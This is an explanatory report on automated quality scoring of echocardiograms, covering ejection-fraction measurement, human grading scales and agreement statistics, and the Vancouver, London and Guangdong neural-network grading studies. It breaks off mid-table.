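# Automated quality grading of echocardiograms as a safeguard for cardiac diagnosis

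## Echocardiogram quality and how people judge it

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors use it to see how large the heart's chambers are, how strongly they pump and whether the valves open and close properly. It is the most common way of imaging the heart in clinical care, according to a University of Oxford page about one of its heart-ultrasound studies. A blurred border or a slice taken at the wrong angle can lead a person or a program to a wrong measurement that looks plausible.

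Automated quality grading software gives each image a quality score, a number or category for how good the image is. Staff can then retake a poor image, leave it out or send it to an expert. A quality gate is a rule that stops or redirects any image with a score below a threshold. Judging such software requires knowing how a poor image spoils a measurement and how far experts agree on which images are poor.

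### How the scan works

The operator, usually a trained sonographer, presses a probe against the patient's chest. The probe sends out pulses of high-frequency sound and picks up the echoes from the boundaries between tissues. The machine uses the delay of each echo to calculate the depth of the boundary, and its strength to set the brightness of the dot on the screen. It repeats this many times a second to build a moving picture of one thin slice of the heart, which it stores as short video clips.

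Ultrasound travels badly through bone and air, so the operator has to aim between the ribs and around the lungs. Only a few places on the chest allow this, and the standard angles, or views, are based on them. For the parasternal views, the operator holds the probe beside the breastbone. The parasternal long-axis view shows the heart lengthwise, and the short-axis view shows it in cross-section. For the apical views, the operator holds the probe lower and further to the left, near the apex (the tip of the heart), and points it up towards the heart's base. The operator turns the probe there to get the apical four-chamber, two-chamber and three-chamber views. These show the full length of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, so the main measurements of pumping depend on them.

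The slice changes when the operator's hand tilts slightly or the patient breathes. The operator also sets the gain, which is the amplification of the returning echoes, and too much or too little of it hides borders. Artefacts, which are marks on the screen that match nothing in the body, persist even though machines have improved. Imaging Technology News (2026), announcing a new guideline from the American Society of Echocardiography, reported that they remain prevalent in every mode of heart ultrasound.

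Cheaper and smaller devices reduce the best image quality an operator can get. Grimaldo, Koethe and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of cardiac image quality from single-probe handheld ultrasound devices*, had registered cardiac sonographers scan 206 patients in a hospital echocardiography laboratory with pocket-sized devices. Graders could interpret 88% of the 518 clips at least at a basic level, but rated only 12% as good. Less experienced people in a busy ward would probably get worse images.

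### From a picture to an ejection fraction

The number that doctors most often take from these pictures is the ejection fraction (EF), the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out:

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

EDV is the end-diastolic volume, when the ventricle is full, and ESV is the end-systolic volume, when it has emptied as far as it will. A flat picture does not contain a volume, so the reader has to build one. The usual way is the biplane method of discs. The reader picks the frames where the ventricle is largest and smallest, in both the four-chamber and the two-chamber apical view, and traces the inner border of the muscle in each. Software then cuts the traced shape into a stack of thin discs, commonly 20, from the base of the ventricle to the apex. Each disc is an ellipse whose two diameters come from the two views. If those diameters are a and b, and L is the length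 of the ventricle, the volume is:

V = (π/4) × (L/20) × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₀b₂₀)

If a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 60 ml after the beat, its EF is 60/120, or 50%. If a blurred border leads the reader to trace the emptied ventricle too wide and measure 72 ml instead of 60 ml, the calculated EF falls to 48/120, or 40%. In an emptied ventricle 7 cm long, tracing the border only about 1.6 mm too far out on every side is enough to cause this drop.

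Doctors generally call an EF of 50% or more preserved and one of 40% or less reduced, and the two groups receive different treatment. Below 35%, doctors consider an implanted defibrillator or a pacemaker that resynchronises the heart. *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function* (Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues, 2025) describes EF as the gatekeeper for many drugs and devices.

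A poor imaging angle can cause a different kind of error called foreshortening, in which the slice misses the true apex and the left ventricle looks too short. The measured end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes are then too small. If both fall in the same proportion, say from 120 and 60 ml to 100 and 50 ml, the EF stays at 50%. If they fall unequally, the EF is wrong too.

Foreshortening more obviously distorts strain, the percentage by which heart muscle changes length during a beat. Software measures strain by following the grainy speckle in the muscle from frame to frame. The average along the length of the left ventricle is called global longitudinal strain, and it is negative because the muscle shortens. *Clinical Applications of Strain Echocardiography* (Thomas, Edvardsen and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American and European echocardiography societies, classifies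 values stronger than −18% as normal and values weaker than −16% as abnormal. It also warns that foreshortened images falsely raise the strain near the apex. Strain at the apex more than twice the average elsewhere is a sign of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle, so foreshortening shifts the measurement toward what is seen in that disease.

### Clear pictures, correct views and usable measurements

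In this field's better studies, image quality means how clearly the structures in the picture can be seen. View correctness is whether the probe's position and angle give the intended slice of the heart. An image can be good on one measure and poor on the other, as when a four-chamber view is sharp but foreshortened.

An image can show the correct view clearly and still be unsuitable for a particular measurement. According to Thomas and colleagues, the standard four-chamber view gives too low a value for strain in the outer wall of the right ventricle, so that measurement needs a version of the view centred on the right ventricle. In the left ventricle, the method of discs, which is used to calculate EF, needs only the inner border of the muscle to be visible. Thomas and colleagues prefer strain software that tracks the full thickness of the wall, which needs the outer border too, so the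 same clip can be good enough for EF but not for strain.

Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), writing as US Food and Drug Administration staff in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a reader's overall impression of a medical image from a metric calculated from its pixels and from a test of whether it serves its clinical task. These three measures can disagree. The paper cites a study of liver CT scans in which readers gave AI-processed low-dose images a slightly higher mean quality score than standard ones (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but found only 84.5% of the tumours on them, against 98.8% on the standard images. The study did not test the low dose and the AI processing separately, so it is unclear which of them hid the tumours. It does show that readers can prefer images on which they find fewer tumours, and a program trained on people's overall impressions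 would learn the same preference.

### The scales people use

Most hospitals grade quality in a few words. At the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital in England, sonographers record each scan as good, adequate, limited or non-diagnostic. "Limited" means that the standard views did not allow a complete assessment, and "non-diagnostic" means that nobody could reliably answer the clinical question from the scan.

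Grimaldo and colleagues graded single clips on a five-level scale. A clip scores 1 if it is too poor for any meaningful interpretation, 2 if some structure or function is visible, 3 if basic interpretation is possible despite suboptimal quality, 4 if interpretation is possible but limited, and 5 if the quality is good. The scale is quick to use but relies heavily on the grader's judgment, since the line between "basic" and "limited" interpretation is not obvious.

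Point charts try to remove that discretion. Nazar, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Echocardiographic Image Quality Assessment*, divided the wall of the left ventricle into segments and graded the inner and outer border of each one separately, on a single frozen frame from each apical view. A sharp border earns 3 points, a mildly blurred one 2, a barely visible one 1, and a border outside the picture none. The grader then adds points for the frame as a whole:

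| What the grader judges | Points | Property it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer borders of all segments | 0 to 42 | Image quality |
| First impression | 1 to 5 | Image quality |
| Artefacts | 1, 2 or 4 | Image quality |
| Gain | 1, 2 or 4 | Image quality |
| Alignment of the imaging axis | 1 or 3 | View correctness |
| Foreshortening | 1 or 3 | View correctness |

The maximum is 61 points per view. The weights came from discussion among experienced cardiologists, who thought borders mattered most. The separate item scores are more informative than the total, because a frame with a wrong axis and a missing apex loses only four points directly. It can still score 57 and would pass a quality check based on the total.

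Nazar and colleagues applied the chart to 268 scans of 230 heart failure patients in Gdańsk who were due to receive an implanted device. The median score across the three apical views combined was 119 out of 183 points. The front (anterior) wall of the ventricle was the hardest to see and the lower (inferior) wall was among the easiest. About 65% of the images showed a clear inner border in at least five segments, but only 30% showed both borders clearly in at least five, which is a problem for measuring full-thickness strain.

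The two-chamber view had the worst image quality. Its axis was correct in 75% of cases and its apex clearly visible in 85%, compared with 93% and 97% for the four-chamber view. The biplane method requires both views. These figures overstate the quality of routine scans, because the team chose the best clips from each scan and excluded patients with unstable images or a missing view.

Nazar and colleagues did not test whether a low score on the chart predicts an incorrect EF or strain measurement, a gap that most such scales share. They describe an exception by Huang and colleagues, who labelled images as poor where the ultrasound measurements differed most from those of a cardiac MRI scan. This method ties the label to actual error but requires an MRI for every patient.

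### Whose pictures come out badly

Poor images are common. *Determinants of image quality in transthoracic echocardiography* (Bana, Grafton-Clarke and colleagues, 2026) examined 70,597 adult scans made at the Norwich hospital between 2010 and 2020. Sonographers had marked 22.1% as limited and 12.2% as non-diagnostic, about a third in total.

Lung disease was the strongest predictor of a poor scan. The odds were about twice as high in patients with lung disease as in otherwise similar patients without it (odds ratio 2.04), which makes physical sense because overinflated lungs put more air in the way of the ultrasound. The odds ratio was 1.87 for suspected heart failure and 1.67 for being a hospital inpatient. An irregular heart rhythm, earlier heart surgery and a pacemaker each raised the odds by about a fifth.

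Studies disagree more about the effect of body size. Bana and colleagues found no difference in average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) between patients with poor scans (28.3) and the rest (28.2), and no difference by sex. By contrast, *The Effect of Obesity on Echocardiographic Image Quality* (Ellenberger, Jeyaprakash and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among 1,108 scans, 21.0% of those in obese patients left the doctor's question unanswered, against 7.8% in other patients. Grimaldo and colleagues found that clips from patients with a BMI above 29 scored about half a grade lower on their five-level scale, and BMI was among the stronger predictors of a poor score in the Gdańsk study.

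The window may explain part of the disagreement. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, a study of scans by people without specialist training, larger patients were much less likely to yield a diagnostic apical image, but the parasternal window showed no clear link with size. A single grade for the whole scan, like the one in Norwich, could obscure that difference. Sonographers may also grade large patients' scans more leniently, though Bana and colleagues could not check this. Body size seems likely to affect image quality, especially in the apical views used to measure EF.

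Patient characteristics are nonetheless poor predictors of an individual scan's quality, so a person or a program has to assess the images themselves. A model combining Bana and colleagues' six predictors had an area under the curve of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their records did not identify the operator, the machine or its settings, which may explain much of what the model missed.

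### How closely graders agree

Programs that learn to grade images learn from human grades, so the level of agreement between people limits how well the software can be expected to perform. Inter-observer agreement is how closely different graders' scores match on the same images, and intra-observer agreement is how closely one grader's scores match when that person grades the same images again. Researchers report each with one of several statistics, which are not interchangeable.

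Percent agreement is the share of images to which both graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand but easily inflated, because graders who call nearly everything "good" will often agree by chance.

Kappa measures agreement between graders, corrected for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders each call 80% of images good, they would agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements, such as 3 against 4, less than large ones, such as 1 against 5.

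Rank correlation measures whether two graders put the images in the same order. It can be perfect even if one always scores a grade lower than the other, so it is a weak guide to how a fixed threshold will perform.

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the images rather than from the graders or chance. It rises when the sample mixes very good and very bad images, even if the graders are no more careful.

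Limits of agreement are the average difference between two methods plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences fall within this range, which is in the same units as the measurement.

In the handheld study by Grimaldo and colleagues, two sonographers agreed moderately (weighted kappa 0.50, correlation 0.60), even though they had attended a calibration session and kept example images beside them while grading. Nazar and colleagues report intraclass correlations above 0.9 for their point chart, both between graders and within one grader. The chart probably is more consistent, since adding up many small, well-defined judgements evens out the errors in each, but part of the gap comes from comparing different statistics on different images. Graders at the same hospital may also share habits, and *Echocardiography image quality assessment* (2025), an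 abstract based on 15,000 scans from a Barcelona hospital, treats variation between centres as a separate problem.

### How much the measurements themselves vary

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* (Dembi, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale of the error that quality grading might reduce. It reviewed 108 studies that compared software measurements of ejection fraction with a reference value, usually a human reading of an echocardiogram. In the typical study, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, and the software had little tendency to read consistently high or low. But errors varied widely between patients. The limits of agreement typically spanned 26 points, and only 10 of the 66 studies that reported limits kept them within ±10 points, the usual distance between treatment thresholds.

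Roberts and colleagues pooled results from 19 studies and found nearly the same result. For ordinary two-dimensional scans, software readings differed from clinicians' by −13.4 to +12.7 percentage points. A software reading of 45% is therefore compatible with a clinician's reading anywhere between about 32% and 58%.

Human measurements of ejection fraction also vary. Roberts and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.83 between different clinicians, 0.88 for one clinician measuring twice, and 0.85 between clinicians and software. By that measure, software agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Dembi and colleagues are less favorable to the software, noting that repeat measurements by experienced readers usually fall within about ±10 points, a narrower range than that of most of the software they reviewed.

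*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) summarises a randomised trial that favoured the software. Cardiologists reviewed an initial estimate of ejection fraction without knowing whether software or a sonographer had produced it. They changed the estimate by more than 5% in 16.8% of the scans assessed by software and 27.2% of those assessed by sonographers. However, these percentages measure how often cardiologists changed the estimates rather than how accurate the estimates were, and seeing an estimate first may bias a reviewer towards it.

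*Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Singhal, Bowyer-Howell and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct evidence on how much of this error comes from poor images, a study of over 14,000 scans. Automated EF had limits of agreement of about ±14.9 points around its average error. The spread was wider in low-quality images and substantially narrower in high-quality ones. This is consistent with blur causing error, but it doesn't prove that better images would fix the problem. Patients whose scans are poor also tend to be sicker, and their hearts may be harder to measure even in a clear image.

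Dembi and colleagues could not summarise how image quality affects agreement because too few studies reported agreement separately by quality. In 28 of the 108 studies, researchers had removed scans with poor images or missing views before the analysis. The published error figures therefore come partly from scans that had already been informally screened for quality, and error in unselected patients may well be larger.

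### Where a quality score can act

Heo and colleagues divide the echocardiography workflow into acquiring the images, measuring them and reporting the result. A quality score can be used at each stage, with different consequences.

During the scan, a live score can prompt the operator to tilt the probe, correct the gain or ask the patient to turn or hold a breath. A bad picture is easiest to replace at this point because the patient is still on the couch. Prompting works only if the operator can change the cause of the poor picture, which isn't possible when, for example, air in a diseased lung blocks the ultrasound.

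A quality score can be used to decide whether to make a measurement. Thomas and colleagues already set such a rule for human readers, advising against reporting global strain if more than three segments of the left ventricle are uninterpretable. Software can apply this kind of rule to every clip. Doing so lowers the yield, the share of scans for which a program or reader gives any result, and the loss can be large. Heo and colleagues cite a study of handheld scans in which software could report an EF for only 61%. If the Norwich pattern holds elsewhere, a strict rule would withhold results most often from patients with lung disease or suspected heart failure, and the latter group most needs an EF.

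A quality score on the finished report helps the cardiologist judge how far to trust an EF of 40%, though it comes too late to improve the images. It can also justify a further test, such as cardiac MRI or a repeat echocardiogram with a contrast agent, which makes the inner border of the ventricle easier to see. A standard echocardiogram costs £93, one with contrast £111, and an MRI between £448 and £639, at the 2024/25 National Health Service tariffs that Bana and colleagues used.

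## Vancouver: a model trained on one cardiologist's repeated grades

Deep-learning software for grading echocardiograms began largely with engineers and cardiologists at the University of British Columbia and Vancouver General Hospital. From 2017 they built a series of neural networks, programs whose internal settings a computer adjusts until their outputs match a set of examples, in this case heart images graded by a physician. The group wanted the score to appear on screen during a scan so that a beginner could watch it rise or fall while moving the probe.

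### From single frames to video

Abdi and colleagues started with the apical four-chamber view in *Automatic quality assessment of echocardiograms using convolutional neural networks* (2017). An expert cardiologist scored each of 6,916 still frames from 0 (not acceptable) to 5 (excellent). All the frames showed the ventricle at its smallest. The team trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects local patterns such as edges and textures, on some of the frames and tested it on the others. The network's scores differed from the cardiologist's by 0.71 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. It took less than 10 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for live use.

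Abdi and colleagues found this error comparable to the cardiologist's own inconsistency on repeat scoring. That makes 0.71 a respectable result, but with differences this small, the scores alone can't show whether the program or the cardiologist is wrong. The average error also wouldn't reveal if the program were the more consistent grader.

A still frame shows no movement and may not be typical of its clip. The group's next network, also from 2017, took in 20 consecutive frames, about half a heartbeat, and covered five views. It passed the patterns found in each frame to a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which combines information over time. The review *Assisted probe guidance in cardiac ultrasound* (Ferraz, Coimbra and Pedrosa, 2023) reports that the network was trained on 2,450 clips and was 85% accurate.

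The team calculated the 85% by subtracting the average gap between the program's score and the physician's from 100%. The program therefore missed by an average of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the 85% is not the share of clips it graded correctly. An error of 0.71 out of 5 is about 14 points on the same scale. Moving to video extended the program to more views, but there is little sign that it made the grading much more precise. The images and scoring rules differed too much for a close comparison.

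One of two physicians scored each clip for the five-view network, using a point chart adapted from one that Gaudet and colleagues designed for heart scans in intensive care. In the original chart, a four-chamber clip can earn 2 points for the ventricles, 2 for the atria (the heart's upper chambers), 2 for visible valves and 2 more if the view shows the valves at their best. Centring adds 1 point, and depth and gain add half a point each, for a maximum of 10. The maximum for a two-chamber clip is 8, so the group divided each total by the maximum for its view to get scores from 0 to 1.

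As with the Gdańsk point chart, the total doesn't show on which items a clip lost points. *Regional quality estimation for echocardiography using deep learning* (2024) criticises earlier work for not separating view correctness from image quality and for giving only one value for the whole image. Ferraz and colleagues also object that an overall score doesn't show why an image is poor or how to improve it. Groups in London and Guangdong later graded named criteria separately.

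In 2018 the Vancouver group put a network for 14 views on an ordinary Android phone. A cable carried the picture from the ultrasound machine to the phone, which displayed the name of the view and a quality score. An early version took up to 1.5 seconds to respond, which frustrated users. The engineers split the network so that the phone could analyse new frames while still combining the earlier ones, which cut the delay to about 0.35 seconds. Ferraz and colleagues point out that the paper on the app reported the app's speed but not the accuracy of its quality scores.

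### One cardiologist, two gradings

The group's most informative study, *On Modelling Label Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Girgis and colleagues, 2019), is about the labels. It describes a first attempt in which several cardiologists graded clips from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Their experience ranged from the third year of postgraduate training to 30 years of practice. They disagreed too much for the grades to be useful, and grading was slow.

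The team then gave the grading to one senior cardiologist with 30 years of experience and reduced the scale to four categories: Poor (below 25%), Fair (25 to 49%), Good (50 to 74%) and Excellent (75% and above). The percentages are of the maximum score for a view on the Gaudet chart. The cardiologist looked at example images before starting and kept the chart beside him, but he assigned the category by judgement rather than by adding up points. He saw neither the patient's history nor the type of machine. If quality changed during a clip, he graded the best frames, because a reader would use those to assess the heart.

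In two weeks the cardiologist graded 14,443 clips from 3,157 patients, covering 14 views and seven models of ultrasound machine. The team trained a network on his grades, but its accuracy was disappointing. Some categories were much more common than others, so the engineers rebalanced the training. That did not help, and they began to suspect that the problem was in the grades.

Two months after the first round, the same cardiologist spent four days regrading 5,151 of the clips. He changed his grade on 47.4% of them, nearly always to a neighbouring category (45.9% of the clips). About 1.5% of the clips moved by two or more categories.

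The team chose the 5,151 clips so that the four categories would be about equally common. Random regrading would therefore match the original grade about 25% of the time, and the observed agreement of 52.6% corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.37. A weighted kappa would be higher, because most changes in grade were small. Still, 0.37 is low for an experienced specialist who was using written category boundaries and being compared only with himself.

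Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cardiologist sometimes graded the same clip differently. Quality is a vague concept even when the categories have numerical limits. A clip can look better after a run of bad ones. The sonographer's hand may have moved during the recording, so that one clip contained both good and bad frames. When the team laid out sample frames, even a layman could see the pictures becoming clearer from Poor to Excellent, but clips with stable grades looked no different from neighbouring clips whose grades had changed.

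Using a single grader removed disagreement between cardiologists from the data but did not resolve it. The network would learn this cardiologist's idea of quality, and a colleague might set the boundaries between grades differently. Hospitals can also disagree, as a Barcelona group later found when two of them graded the same images differently.

### From a mean and a spread to a grade

Liao and colleagues assumed that the cardiologist's opinion of a clip varies around a central value and that each grade is one draw from that range, whereas an ordinary network trained on these grades would treat each one as exact. Statisticians call this kind of variation in opinion aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the observations that more data of the same kind will not remove.

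The Vancouver network takes ten consecutive frames, each shrunk to 120 by 120 pixels. A convolutional network extracts patterns from each frame, and an LSTM combines them over time. Two small output units then produce a mean m, which estimates quality between 0 and 1, and a standard deviation s, which measures the spread of the cardiologist's likely opinions. A single network handles all 14 views.

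The cardiologist supplied categories, however, and not numbers. The team linked the two by drawing a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s over the quality scale. The probability of a category is the area under the curve between that category's lower bound l and upper bound u:

area = Φ((u − m)/s) − Φ((l − m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Some of the curve extends below 0 or above 1, where no grade exists, so the program divides each of the four areas by their sum to make the probabilities add up to one.

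Suppose the network gives a clip a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.10. The upper bound of Good, 0.75, is half a standard deviation above the mean, and the lower bound, 0.50, is two standard deviations below it. The area for Good is Φ(0.5) − Φ(−2), or 0.691 − 0.023, which is about 0.669. The same calculation for the other categories gives:

| Category | Bounds | Area under the curve | Probability after rescaling |
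|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 0.25 | less than 0.001 | 0% |
| Fair | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.023 | 2% |
| Good | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.669 | 67% |
| Excellent | 0.75 to 1 | 0.307 | 31% |

During training, the computer adjusts the network to make the cardiologist's actual grades as probable as possible. For a clip with two grades, it minimises this penalty:

penalty = −½ ln(probability of first grade) − ½ ln(probability of second grade)

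If the cardiologist called the example clip Good both times, the penalty is 0.40, and a more certain prediction, with the spread narrowed to 0.05, would reduce it to 0.17. If he called it Good once and Excellent once, the penalty is 0.79, and narrowing the spread would raise it to 1.01. Over thousands of clips, this pushes the network towards small spreads where grades are stable and larger ones where they vary. The method also works with one grade per clip, because the network is trained on many similar clips with different grades.

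The spread is still an imperfect measure of the cardiologist's uncertainty. If the network moves the disputed clip's mean to 0.75, the border between Good and Excellent, the two grades become equally likely even with a very narrow spread, and the penalty falls to 0.69. A clip that the cardiologist found hard to judge can therefore receive the same pair of grades as a clip whose quality is exactly on a border, and four broad categories give the network little information to distinguish them.

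The team measured areas to improve on a 1994 method that uses the height of the curve at a single point, here the middle of the category. A height is not a probability and can exceed 1, as in the example, where the curve is about 3.0 high at the middle of Good. The older version also needed a learning rate ten times smaller before its training would settle. Using areas raised accuracy modestly, by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

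Liao and colleagues also tried a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. With a mean of 0.70 and a scale of 0.10, it gives the example clip a probability of about 65% for Good, 29% for Excellent and 6% for Fair. The fatter tails give unlikely grades more probability than a bell curve would, so a stray grade has less effect on the network's training.

### More grades or more clips

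The team set aside 971 of the twice-graded clips for testing, all from patients whose other clips were not used in training. For each test clip, the team took the midpoint of the category the cardiologist had chosen, or the average of the two midpoints if his two grades differed. It then measured how far the network's mean was from that value.

The team trained the networks on three sets of clips: 4,180 clips with a single grade each, the same clips with both grades, and about 13,500 clips with a single grade each. The single grades come from the cardiologist's first round. The table gives the average error on the 0-to-1 scale, followed by the share of test clips the team counted as correct.

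| Method | 4,180 clips, one grade | 4,180 clips, two grades | About 13,500 clips, one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (one number, no spread) | 0.112 (77.4%) | 0.101 (81.6%) | 0.112 (77.1%) |
| Bell curve | 0.114 (77.0%) | 0.095 (82.9%) | 0.100 (81.1%) |
| Laplace curve | not tested | 0.097 (81.9%) | 0.093 (82.8%) |

The published headline result is that error on the large set fell from 0.11 with ordinary regression to 0.09 with the Laplace version. The improvement of 0.019 is statistically significant but small, since each category on the scale is 0.25 wide.

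Tripling the number of clips did not reduce the error of ordinary regression, while a second grade on the original clips reduced it by about a tenth. The bell-curve version also did better with second grades than with extra clips, though that difference was significant only at the 90% level. The Laplace version did slightly better with the extra clips. Liao and colleagues conclude that relabelling is more economical, and their results support this for a team using a standard network. A team willing to model the spread could get as much from a large set of single grades.

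Averaging the two grades seems to account for much of the benefit. When the computer picked one of them at random each time it used a clip, instead of giving both equal weight, accuracy for ordinary regression fell from 81.6% to 78.4%. The bell-curve version hardly changed (82.9% against 82.2%), as expected, since it already allows for noise in the grades.

Second grades may also have helped for another reason. The cardiologist's habits seem to have shifted between the two rounds, since networks trained on the first set and on the second confused the middle and outer categories in opposite directions. The test combined grades from both rounds, so a network trained on both could learn both sets of habits, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from cleaner labels. This cannot explain all the results, because the lowest error came from a network trained only on first-round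 grades.

The team also tried to save labour by using grades for only the clips that the network classified with the least certainty, up to about half of the total. These networks did no better than those trained on all the clips. Clips that look easy apparently still help a network learn what the cardiologist means by each category.

### A lenient test with one judge

The accuracy figures depend on a generous rule. Liao and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within either of the cardiologist's two grades for the clip, or anywhere between them. If he graded a clip Good and then Excellent, any score above 0.50 was correct. If he graded it Poor and then Good, any score up to 0.75 was correct, including all of Fair, a grade he had not given the clip.

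The rule makes the most doubtful clips the easiest to get right. The bell-curve network with the best overall accuracy, 82.9%, scored about 96% on clips whose grade had changed and 72% on those whose grade had not. The 72% is the better measure of how well the network grades, because a correct answer there had to match a single category. Even 72% may overstate its ability, because clips that get the same grade twice are probably clearer cases on average.

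The error figure, by contrast, may understate the network's accuracy. Treating every Good clip as exactly 0.625 ignores real differences within the category. If quality were spread evenly across a category, a program that measured it perfectly would still show an average error of about 0.06. The network's 0.09 is not far above that, and coarse grades leave little room to show a lower error.

Neither figure measures whether the spread is right. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution of the cardiologist's opinion is unknown, so they used accuracy and error as substitutes. They also compared the network's stated confidence with how often it was correct. For the bell-curve network trained on both grades, the two differed by 22.5 percentage points on average, about the same as for ordinary regression (22.8). The lenient rule may explain part of the gap, since it gives credit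 for two categories while the confidence refers to one. But a hospital would still need to recalibrate the numbers before trusting "67% Good" or using it to set a quality gate.

The network also worked with less detail than the cardiologist. He graded the original images, in which the ultrasound picture was at least about 400 pixels across, while the network received versions shrunk to 120 pixels across. Fine blurring at the border of the ventricle may partly disappear at that size. The test also included 147 clips of one short-axis view but only 11 of the view from above the breastbone, so the overall average gives little information about performance on the rarer views.

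The same cardiologist, working at the same hospital, assigned the grades for both training and testing, so the results show how well the network reproduces his grading. Ferraz and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the field, where most datasets come from a single centre or manufacturer and are labelled by one or a few people. They recommend using images from several hospitals and manufacturers, graded by several qualified experts.

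### Handheld scanners

The group had built its phone app for people working outside the echocardiography laboratory, who often use pocket-sized scanners, but the training clips came mostly from cart-based machines. In the University of British Columbia thesis *Generalization performance of deep models for assessing echo image quality*, Fung (2020) tested whether the model's grading would also work on images from handheld scanners. A sonographer scanned 107 outpatients twice, once with a cart-based machine and once with a handheld device, recording nine views each time. Two expert physicians and the model then graded the images.

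The model agreed with the physicians about as well on handheld clips as on cart-based ones, in both percent agreement and weighted kappa. This evidence is useful, and it adds two judges besides the senior cardiologist. The physicians also defined quality more specifically, as the percentage of the ventricle's inner border that they could see, which is closer to what a reader needs for EF. But one sonographer made every scan, so the thesis doesn't show how well the model grades the kinds of bad images that beginners produce.

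A later study from the group, Luong, Jafari and colleagues' *Validation of machine learning models for estimation of left ventricular ejection fraction* (2024), shows how much poor handheld images can limit automated measurement. Seven physicians and two nurse practitioners scanned 138 patients at a heart failure clinic. The software that calculated EF did not use the quality network. The researchers excluded any clip in which the software could not outline the left ventricle in 30 consecutive frames, which amounts to a simple quality check.

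Only 341 of the 1,257 clips (27%) passed. An expert could estimate EF by eye from 851 (68%) but could trace the ventricle in just 245 (19%). Some of the exclusions probably reflect the view, because the clinicians also recorded the parasternal long-axis view and the software calculates EF from apical clips, though the researchers attributed all the exclusions to insufficient quality. The software produced an EF for 91 of the 138 patients (66%), while the expert could estimate it by eye for 124 (90%) with all the clips available.

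On the clips that passed, the software agreed well with the reference values, with intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.84. When Luong and colleagues averaged the results for each patient, the correlations dropped to between 0.27 and 0.57. The study was small and its estimates are imprecise. In the comparison with formal echocardiogram reports, the confidence interval for single clips ran from 0.14 to 1.00. Still, doctors need a dependable EF for each patient, and on this evidence, filtering out nearly three-quarters of the clips did not provide one.

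### Patients on ventilators

For its main clinical test of the quality score, the Vancouver group used existing hospital scans from 2010 to 2015. It compared 175 patients on mechanical ventilators with two matched groups of 175 inpatients breathing on their own. Staff had scanned one group in the echocardiography laboratory and the other with portable machines. The model graded 14,086 clips from nine views. It named the view correctly in 87% of cases, and Ferraz and colleagues list its average quality error as 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale.

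For each scan, the researchers averaged the model's highest quality scores for the views. The ventilated patients' scans averaged 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.56). The study's abstract gives averages of 0.61 for the laboratory scans and 0.64 for the portable scans. Ferraz and colleagues report these last two figures the other way round, which would fit the usual expectation that laboratory scans are better. In both versions, the ventilated patients' scans had the lowest average quality score.

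The differences between the groups, 0.06 and 0.09, are smaller than the model's average error on a clip. The comparison can still hold, because random errors largely cancel out over 175 scans, but the error matters for individual patients. All three averages fall in the range that the senior cardiologist had called Good, and a scan scoring 0.55 could easily belong to any group. The score is better suited to comparing wards or tracking a department's quality over time than to deciding whether one borderline scan is acceptable.

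Physical causes make the result plausible. Liao and colleagues note that ventilated patients usually lie on their backs during scans, which may give poorer images than the standard position on the left side. Dressings after chest surgery can also cover the places where the probe should go. In a much larger study in Norwich, Bana and colleagues found more poor scans among inpatients, but their records of patients' positions were incomplete, so the study cannot show how much of the problem comes from posture.

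The Vancouver researchers also checked whether the score was related to how useful the scan was. They counted how many of 12 standard items, such as measurements of the heart's chambers and function, appeared in each written report. Reports on ventilated patients were the least complete. In all three groups, scans with higher quality scores tended to have more complete reports. The statistical model weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable.

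This is stronger evidence than agreement with a grader, because the cardiologists who wrote the reports did not know the model's scores. They left out more items when the model rated the images lower, which suggests that the model detected something that affects clinical work. A complete report can still contain wrong numbers, and the researchers did not compare the reported values with a better measurement such as cardiac MRI. Cardiologists may also leave out items for reasons unrelated to the images, for instance when the intensive care team has asked one urgent question.

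The model graded the scans years after they were taken and nobody acted on the scores, so the study could not test whether a score shown during the scan would have led to better pictures.

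## London and Guangdong: scores built from named criteria

Groups in London and Guangdong split quality into stated criteria because a single overall score is vague. The London group trained a network to copy experts' scores on four criteria. The Guangdong group trained a network to find the parts of the heart, then used a checklist to score what it found. The Guangdong group also tested whether doctors disagreed more about ejection fraction when the score was low.

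### London: four scores for each frame

Labs, Vrettos and colleagues (2022), in *Automated assessment of transthoracic echocardiogram image quality using deep neural networks*, describe a system from the University of West London and Imperial College Healthcare, a group of London hospitals. With advice from heart specialists, the team chose 23 items for two views, the apical four-chamber and the parasternal long-axis. The items fall under four criteria, each worth up to 10 points:

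| Criterion | Four-chamber view | Parasternal long-axis view |
|---|---|---|
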